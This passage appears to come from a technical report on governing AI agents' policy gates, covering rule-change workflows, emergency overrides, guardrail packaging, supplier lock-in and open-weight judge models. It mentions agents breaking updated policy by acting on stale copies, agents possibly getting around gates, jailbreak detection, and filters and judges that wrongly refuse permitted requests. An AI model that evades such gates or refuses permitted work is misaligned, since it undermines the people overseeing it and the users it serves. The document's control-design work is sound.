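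The trial compared agents with and without the whole system, so it doesn't test the division between owner and team. The evidence for that division is the proof and the code's tests, which caught all 23 deliberately introduced faults that changed the code's behaviour.

### From proposal to release

Suppose the head of procurement wants to raise the limit to 7,500 euros but count a supplier's orders over seven days instead of one. The change could go through these stages:

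| Stage | In the example | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The head of procurement writes down the new rule and her reasons | Changes that nobody with authority wanted |
| Comparison | An engineer runs the old and new gates on last quarter's orders and lists every order they treat differently | Side effects |
| Approval | The head of procurement reads the list and signs that exact version | Correct code for the wrong rule |
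| Full test run | The testers run the tests for this rule and all others | Coding errors and damage to other rules |
| Log-only trial | For two weeks, the new gate records its decisions while the old one stays in charge | Situations missing from the tests and the old orders |
| Gradual release | One department's agent uses the new gate first | Problems that arise when the agent and staff react to real decisions |
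| Rollback | The engineer restores the old rule | Nothing new, but it limits the damage from earlier misses |

This change might alter only two numbers in the code, and the head of procurement could learn little about its effects from them. The list of orders is more useful because it shows that a single order for 6,000 euros would now go through, while the third of three 3,000-euro orders on consecutive days would now wait. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) calls such a list a "decision diff" and sorts it into newly allowed, newly reviewed and newly denied cases.

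The comparison has to look for legitimate work that the new version would block, as well as for new risks. Shivakumar and colleagues systematically altered policies to produce 67 versions and checked whether their analysis detected the changes. Seven versions were invalid, and 31 left the analysis's verdicts unchanged. Of the other 29, 22 blocked legitimate work, five allowed too much and two did both. People's edits may go wrong in different proportions. But in another example, a change meant to widen a policy raised the number of permitted call sequences from 11 to 15 while blocking one of the original 11.

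When a model judge applies a rule, experts have to compare the decisions under the old and new versions. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists at the company relabel a fixed set of posts under a new content policy. Managers can then see which posts change category before anyone adjusts a model. The company then tests its models and human reviewers against the new labels.

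The test run can also mislead if the tests don't change with the rule. None of the totals in the company's twelve tests exceeds 7,000 euros, so the new rule allows every order in them. If the testers updated only the expected results, a gate that allowed everything would pass the whole suite. The tests need new amounts just below, at and above 7,500 euros, and orders spread over a week.

In a log-only trial, as in a replay, the agent can't react to the new gate's blocks. Releasing the gate gradually can show whether the agent waits for approval or tries another supplier when blocked, while putting few orders at risk.

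To roll back a faulty rule, the engineer should republish the old one under a new version number. The faulty version stays in the history, and the log still shows which rule applied to each order. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which covers updates to AI components, describes milder options, such as returning a component to trial mode or restricting it to low-risk settings. None of these measures recalls an order that has reached a supplier, so someone should list the orders that the faulty version allowed.

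Agents also have to stop using old copies of the policy. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested agents after a policy change. Those that acted on a stored copy broke the current policy in 120 of 240 evaluations and completed none of the 120 actions it permitted. Agents that reread the policy first broke it in 1 of 240 evaluations and completed all 120 permitted actions. The 50 percent failure rate probably reflects the researchers' mix of test cases, but rereading clearly solved most of the problem. A company should check for copies in agents' instructions and long-term memory, because updating the gate doesn't change them.

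### Distributing guardrails as a package

OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, shows one way to give many teams the same guardrails. In its example, a private equity firm's assistant has guardrails that check text for personal data, harmful content, off-topic questions and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. A shared repository contains the guardrail settings and a readable policy document. Any team can install these as a package with one command, and the repository's history records every change.

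But the command in the guide doesn't specify a version, so two teams that install the package a month apart can get different rules, and a team that never upgrades keeps its old ones. A company should number each release, have teams install a specified release, and log its number with every decision. Teams can also forget to use the package or call the model without it, so the most important rules belong in a gate outside the teams' code.

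OpenAI recommends running the tests after every change to the repository. In the example, all guardrails score 100 percent on 21 texts, but only eight are jailbreaks. By the calculation from the previous section, a guardrail that catches all eight could still miss up to 31 percent of similar attempts.

The guide also includes a program that adjusts the guardrails' thresholds and saves the new settings when the scores improve. In the published run, lowering one threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raised the share of jailbreaks detected from 75 to 100 percent. But the program also lowered the threshold for off-topic questions twice, which can block more legitimate questions. It apparently did this because the test texts were labeled only for jailbreaks, so the off-topic guardrail scored zero. The program should propose new thresholds, and the policy owner should approve them like any other change.

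### Finding what to redo

Each rule should link to its source sentence, the tool arguments it uses, its code and its tests. When something changes, these links list what to check. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats such a list only as a first filter, because a large change may affect no decisions while a small change in settings may affect many. Someone still has to review each item.

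If a law changes, the team follows the links from the amended article to the rules based on it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply. A company could look up its rules for Articles 8 to 15 and postpone their start date without rewriting them. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend storing the date a provision applies separately from the date it became known, so that tests don't treat a future duty as current.

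The same regulation also added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. No rule refers to new provisions like these yet, so the links don't lead to them. Someone has to read the amendment to find duties missing from the list.

If a tool changes, the team follows the links from its arguments. Renaming the "amount" field is relatively easy to notice, because a good gate reports an error when the field is missing. A change is harder to notice if "amount" keeps its name but starts to include tax. Millstone and colleagues recommend giving each description of a tool's data a named owner and releasing it together with the rules that depend on it. Many tools lack such a description. Millstone and colleagues cite a count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers, of which only 234 described the structure of their results.

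A new tool needs a wider check. If the purchasing agent gains a tool for renewing subscriptions, it can spend money without creating an order, so the payment would bypass the old gate. The team should compare the new tool with every rule about spending, even though no rule is linked to it yet.

When a team replaces the model, the meaning of the rules and the gate's code can stay the same, but the team has to repeat the tests that involve the agent. If a judge uses the new model, the team also has to compare the judge's verdicts with experts' again. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of important tests after any change to the model, its instructions or the documents it consults. The wording of answers may differ, but a new violation or a weaker refusal counts as a failure.

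Results can also shift without a planned change, for example after a supplier's update. Pinterest periodically repeats a test with the same model, instructions and posts. A different score suggests a technical cause, while a lower score on new posts suggests that the material has changed. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a trial in which agents were due for re-evaluation every seven days. The trial's first check used only five prompts per agent, too few to detect rare violations.

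After an incident, the team uses the trace to find the version of the rules in force at the time and replays the same call against it. If the gate blocks the replayed call, the agent probably got around the gate during the incident or the gate received different facts. If the gate allows the call, the team checks whether the code matches the rule and whether the rule matches the policy. The gap may be in the policy itself, and only the policy's owner can close it. In each case, the team should write a test that reproduces the incident and confirm that it fails before the repair and passes afterwards.

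### Exceptions and emergency overrides

Some changes are meant to be temporary. Before a trade fair, the head of procurement might let the agent order up to 20,000 euros of work from one stand builder. If the engineer raises the general limit, someone has to remember to lower it again. A separate exception is safer. It lists the supplier, amount, reason, approver and expiry date, and the gate logs each order that uses it. If the head of procurement renews the exception every few months, she should probably change the rule.

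An emergency override has to work faster. When a warehouse floods at night, the company may need pumps before the head of procurement or her deputy wakes up. The policy can let two managers on duty jointly approve an override that covers one order up to a fixed amount and expires after four hours. The gate should still check the supplier and record the order. The head of procurement reviews the order the next morning. Stopping the agent is less risky than letting it spend more, so any manager on duty should be able to stop it alone.

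An expiry date helps only if the gate checks it immediately before the tool runs, and the gate should recheck every approval and exception at that point. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) analysed 17 published security notices about approvals in software products. In five of them, an approval remained valid after someone had changed the script, configuration or policy it depended on. In the other twelve, the product did more than the approval covered. The paper selected known faults, so these numbers don't show how common such faults are. OBPE's published prototype has a related gap, since it doesn't cancel requests awaiting approval when the policies change.

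### How many organisations work this way

There is little evidence on how companies approve and update these rules in practice. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm KPMG, in which 75 percent of leaders at large companies named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. The survey measures leaders' priorities, and they could give that answer even if their engineers change limits without approval.

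Most of the procedures described here are proposals, prototypes or a vendor's advice, so they don't show how many organisations separate these roles, try out rules in log-only mode or let exceptions expire. Pinterest's account is better evidence because it describes a system in use, but it comes from the company's own staff and concerns content moderation.

An internal auditor could check how a company handles rule changes by picking the last ten changes to its gates and asking for the approval, the comparison with the old rule and the test results for each. The auditor should take the sample from the running system's change history, because a list of approved changes would leave out any that nobody approved.

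## Keeping rules and evidence independent of suppliers

Most companies rent at least part of what controls their agents, such as the model, the cloud gateway, the guardrails or the testing tools. This is often sensible, but a supplier's update to a model or filter can change how an agent behaves even when the company approves every change to its own rules. The company is still responsible for those rules, so it needs to be able to read them, show that they worked, and move them elsewhere if the supplier raises its prices or closes.

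Stacklok's *How to thrive in a multi-model world* gives the example of Builder.ai, a platform once valued at $1.3 billion. When it collapsed in 2025, customers lost access to systems and data that their operations depended on. Stacklok has an interest in such stories because it sells an open platform for agents, but its list of warning signs is still useful. The list includes guardrails written in a policy language with only one implementation, and test suites and traces that exist only in one vendor's console.

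### Four ways to lose control

| What the supplier holds | Sign that the company has lost control | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in a format that only one product reads | Nobody can state the current rule without opening the product, and the exported file runs nowhere else | Keep the rule record and its source sentence in the company's own repository, and treat the product's version as a copy |
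| Default filters that the company can't see | The agent refuses permitted requests, and the log names none of the company's rules | Log which layer refused; in a test environment, run permitted requests with the company's own guardrails switched off |
| A judge model that changes without notice | Verdicts on a fixed set of cases shift although the company changed nothing | Ask for a fixed version or run an open-weight model; repeat the fixed cases every week |
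| Tests and logs in the supplier's console | The company can't rerun last quarter's tests, or its auditor needs the supplier's help to read a trace | Copy tests, results and traces to the company's own storage every day |

Hidden filters are easy to mistake for a fault in the agent. Suppose a pharmacist asks a pharmacy's agent for the maximum dose of a sleeping pill, and a filter against self-harm blocks the answer. The log shows only an error from the model's supplier, so an engineer may spend days looking for a mistake in the pharmacy's own rules. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM, notes that suppliers often describe the principles behind their default guardrails vaguely, and that customers don't control those principles.

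To notice a changed judge, the company has to know how much the verdicts vary when the judge stays the same. If two runs over the same 200 cases usually differ in two or three verdicts, and this week's run differs from the previous one in fifteen, the supplier has probably changed something.

Before anything goes wrong, a company needs to check how long its supplier keeps logs. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies to logs under the deployer's control, so it may not cover those the supplier holds. Even then, a company whose supplier deletes logs after 30 days would have little to show a regulator.

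### The case for a supplier's guardrails

A supplier that serves thousands of customers sees many attacks and can block a new jailbreak for every customer at once. A single company might not hear of that jailbreak for weeks. The supplier also spreads the cost of specialists and labelled examples across its customers.

A policy built into a classifier can also be more accurate and need less computation to apply than one written in a prompt. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents Iris, a classifier from the company Reflection that learned a fixed policy of 14 harm categories in training. It scores a text in one pass, without reading any instructions. When each model could flag at most 5 percent of harmless texts, Iris caught 78.6 percent of harmful requests, compared with 66.1 percent for the next best model, and 93.2 percent of harmful responses, compared with 65.7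 percent. The seven competing models used about 2 to 14 times as much computation per text. Reflection ran this comparison on its own benchmark and with its own policy, which favours its model.

However, a general list of harms does not include a company's own spending limit, and a company would have to retrain Iris to change the policy it applies. Reflection has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a company can at least keep one version unchanged. Iris is also intended for conversations in English, and Reflection has not yet extended it to agents' tool calls.

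### Who governs Open Policy Agent and Cedar

The company can run an open policy engine itself for rules that code can check. The two best known are Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose engine with its own language called Rego, and Cedar, the language that AWS uses in AgentCore. Both now belong to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects so that no single vendor controls them.

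Open Policy Agent joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) in 2018 and reached its highest level, "graduated", in February 2021. According to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021), the project had maintainers from four organisations: Google, Microsoft, VMware and Styra, the project creators' company.

In 2025, the creators of Open Policy Agent and many of Styra's staff moved to Apple, which uses the engine to control access to its cloud services. According to the project's announcement, its governance, licence and list of maintainers would stay the same. Styra also offered the project several of its tools, including its formerly commercial version of the engine. heise online's *Apple acquires developer of the Open Policy Agent* also reported that the foundation would continue to manage the code. Customers that relied on Styra for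 support had to find out who would provide it in future, but they could keep running the same engine.

Cedar's governance is less settled. CNCF accepted it on 8 October 2025 at the Sandbox level, the lowest of its three levels, and it appears to still be there. The CNCF guide describes Sandbox projects as "experimental and early stage", and the foundation examines them closely only when they apply for the next level. AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* names Cloudflare and MongoDB among the adopters and maintainers and calls the project's governance "evolving". An AWS team still leads development.

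The Sandbox level is a weak reason to avoid Cedar, because it concerns the project's organisation more than the quality of its code. Cedar's public repositories also include a separate implementation in Go and a shared set of tests, so rules written in Cedar don't depend on one program.

An open language makes only part of the gate portable. A company that moves its rules from AgentCore to another engine has to give the new engine the same facts about each call, under the same names. It also has to replace any of Dogwood's conditions that depend on earlier events, but it can avoid part of this work by keeping running totals in its own database.

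### Open-weight judges that take the customer's policy

A company can also run its own model judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that take a written policy and a text, and return a verdict with their reasoning. The customer writes the policy and can change it without retraining the model. According to its help pages, OpenAI does not serve these models through its own interface, so customers run them on infrastructure they control, where nobody else can update the judge without their knowledge.

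Some dependence on the supplier remains. OpenAI's model description *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* says that the larger model works correctly only with OpenAI's own message format, harmony. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an open-source wrapper that hides this format from users. The wrapper sends the model a policy and a text and returns the verdict in a standard form. If the wrapper can't find a verdict in the model's reply, it treats the text as a violation.

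OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a successor to these models, and Ovalle and colleagues still tested them in November 2026. They also tested Shieldstral, a newer and much smaller model from the French company Mistral that follows a policy in the same way.

Such judges are weakest on long policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The models had to list exactly the rules that the conversation violated, typically five to seven. The table gives the share of lists that were entirely correct.

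| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules (16 on average) | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions (29) | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| The same kinds of rules in invented terminology (33) | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

This measure is strict because one wrong rule makes the whole answer count as wrong. If errors were independent, getting 46.5 percent of 16-rule policies completely right would mean judging about 95 percent of individual rules correctly. The drop from 38.6 to 2.0 percent is still large, and it matters because most company policies contain exceptions.

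In the test shown in the last column, the researchers gave the model one rule together with the parts of the policy that affected it, and the success rate with exceptions rose from 2.0 to 42.3 percent. An engineer can do the same by sending the judge each rule with its exceptions and definitions. This takes one request per rule, so it helps to send only the rules that concern the proposed action. Terms that only the company uses need particular care, because even GPT-5.5 did badly with unfamiliar concepts.

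Guardrails can also block harmless messages. In Mozilla.ai's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless prompts in one collection and 44 percent in another. Both collections, XSTest and OR-Bench, consist of prompts that tend to provoke unnecessary refusals, so the rate should be lower for ordinary messages. The rate also depends on the policy, so a company has to measure it with its own.

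OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model can be slow and expensive to run on every text. A company can start with the ready-made policies for protecting teenagers in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write new ones. The policy owner should approve a borrowed policy like any other rule.

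### One source compiled for several products

A company that uses several products can write each rule once and generate the version that each product needs. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) does this for coding agents. An agent's definition lists the tools it may use and the folders it may write to. A compiler translates the definition into the formats of seven coding products, including Cursor, Claude Code and Codex.

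Madatha argues that the permissions survive the translation under three assumptions:

1. The compiler's output depends only on the definition, and the compiler adds or removes no tools or folders.
2. Checks of the definition run before compilation, and a violation stops it.
3. Each coding tool reads the compiled file as the same list of tools and folders.

Each compiled file therefore declares the same permissions, but Madatha explicitly doesn't assume that the coding tool enforces them. Claude Code rejects tools outside the list. Cursor relies mostly on indirect limits, plus a check that runs before each shell command. Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro had little or no enforcement at this level in June 2026. An agent labelled "read only" in two products might therefore be able to delete files in one of them.

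In Madatha's tests, all 237 definitions compiled for all seven tools, and the checks caught all 45 planted violations. He points out that this shows only that the checks catch what he built them to catch. He has not yet tested the third assumption, though he estimates that checking it for one coding tool would take a day. A company can also ask the agent in each product to use a forbidden tool. If the call succeeds, the rule needs a gate outside that product.

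Many organisations would first have to write the permissions down. In Madatha's survey of 10,008 public code repositories, fewer than 1 percent of 6,145 agent configuration files declared any permissions. The exact share is uncertain because he found only 31 that did, and the formats are hard to search automatically.

Baracaldo and colleagues offer a neutral format for rules about what an agent may write. Each plain text file lists what a reply can and cannot contain, how the agent should decline, and which error the software should raise after a violation. A company can use the same file to generate test prompts and to instruct a judge at runtime. For example, it could specify how its agent may talk about competitors, a subject that few public datasets cover. Each file also records its version, which IBM needed when an auditor certified its model development under ISO/IEC 42001.

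The compiler can become a dependency too, especially if its maker keeps it private, as Corners does with NOMOS. A company should keep a working copy of any compiler it relies on, or at least rules simple enough to edit by hand.

### Choosing an arrangement

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | What can change without the company's consent | What the company keeps if it leaves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
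| Supplier's built-in guardrails | The supplier, though customers may adjust some settings | Filters, judges and thresholds | Whatever it has exported | Rules may not fit the company |
| Open policy engine run by the company | The company | Nothing until it upgrades | Rules, tests and logs | The company has to run the engine and supply the facts |
| Open-weight judge run by the company | The company | Nothing until it replaces the model | The policy, labelled cases and the model itself | Hardware costs; weak on long policies |
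| Neutral source compiled for several products | The company | How each product enforces the result | The source and its tests | Each product needs its own tests |

Stacklok argues that a company should own every part of the system around its model, but concedes that integrated products are often very good and that standardising too early can lock in designs that should keep changing. For a small firm with one low-risk agent, running its own judge would probably cost more than it is worth.

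The choice can differ from rule to rule. A supplier's experience helps most against attacks that are similar across companies, such as jailbreaks and hidden instructions in emails, but helps little with a spending limit, a refund policy or a list of approved vendors. A company can rent protection against those attacks and keep its own rules in an engine or judge that it controls. It should hold the tests and logs for both, because it needs them to evaluate the rented protection.

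### Limits that the supplier sets for every customer

Suppliers set some limits that a customer's policy can't override. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own risk framework, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists safeguards that block requests among its measures for deployed models. OpenAI sets these limits to prevent serious misuse by anyone.

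An action therefore goes ahead only if both sides permit it:

allowed = permitted by the company's rules ∧ permitted by the supplier's limits

The company can be stricter than its supplier but not more lenient. A bank might authorise an agent to look for security flaws in the bank's own network, but the model's supplier might block the work. The bank should test such tasks before it signs a contract, ask whether the supplier grants exceptions, and have another way to do the work.

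The bank also shouldn't count the supplier's limit as one of its own controls. If the supplier relaxes the limit, an action that the bank's policy forbids could start to go through, so the bank needs its own gate even when the supplier currently blocks that action. Running an open-weight model removes the risk of later changes, but the model keeps whatever refusals it learned in training.

### What regulated firms must keep when they outsource

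The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that uses outside technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. It must keep a register of its contracts for these services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs an exit strategy, with documented plans that it tests and reviews periodically.

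Article 30 requires the contracts to let the firm recover its data in an easily accessible format if the supplier fails or the contract ends. For critical or important functions, the supplier must also grant rights of access, inspection and audit, and continue the service during a transition period.

DORA was not written for agents, and its wording on returning data doesn't mention rules, judge instructions or test cases. A bank that stores these with a supplier should list them in the contract.

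Firms outside finance can use industry guidance. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to read their suppliers' audit reports, ask for evidence of AI-specific controls and document their own settings. Customers should also record who is responsible for auditing each control, and check that the supplier's fixes work for their own uses. A supplier's certificate can't show that a customer's 5,000-euro limit works, because the auditor never tested that limit.

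### The exit test

Stacklok recommends that, before signing, buyers have the supplier demonstrate an export of their agents, memory, tests and policies and explain in writing what a migration would involve. However, an exported file can open in another product and still produce different decisions, so a stronger test is to move one rule and its tests to a second product and compare the results.

The purchasing limit is a good candidate. An engineer takes the rule record, the twelve tests and a month of logged orders from the company's own storage, without help from the current supplier. She writes the rule for the second product, which must not be able to place real orders, and runs the tests on both products. She then replays the logged orders with the exchange rates and approvals that applied at the time.

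She should compare the decisions one by one, because two products that each hold 200 orders may be holding different ones. A mismatch might come from a translation error, a missing fact or a hidden filter in the old product. The products may also treat incomplete data differently. If an order arrives without an amount, one product might skip the rule while the other holds the order.

A judge needs a slightly different comparison because its verdicts vary between runs. The engineer runs the old and new judges several times each, with the same policy and the same expert-labelled cases. Agreement with the experts' labels matters more than agreement between the judges, because the old judge may have been wrong.

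Suppose both products pass all twelve purchasing tests but disagree on 4 of 10,000 logged orders. The agent placed all four shortly after midnight. The old product counts days in local time, while the new one uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is an hour behind German time in winter. The new product therefore counts an order placed at half past midnight on Tuesday towards Monday's total, and the gate holds it. The head of procurement decides that local time applies, and the engineer adds a thirteenth test.
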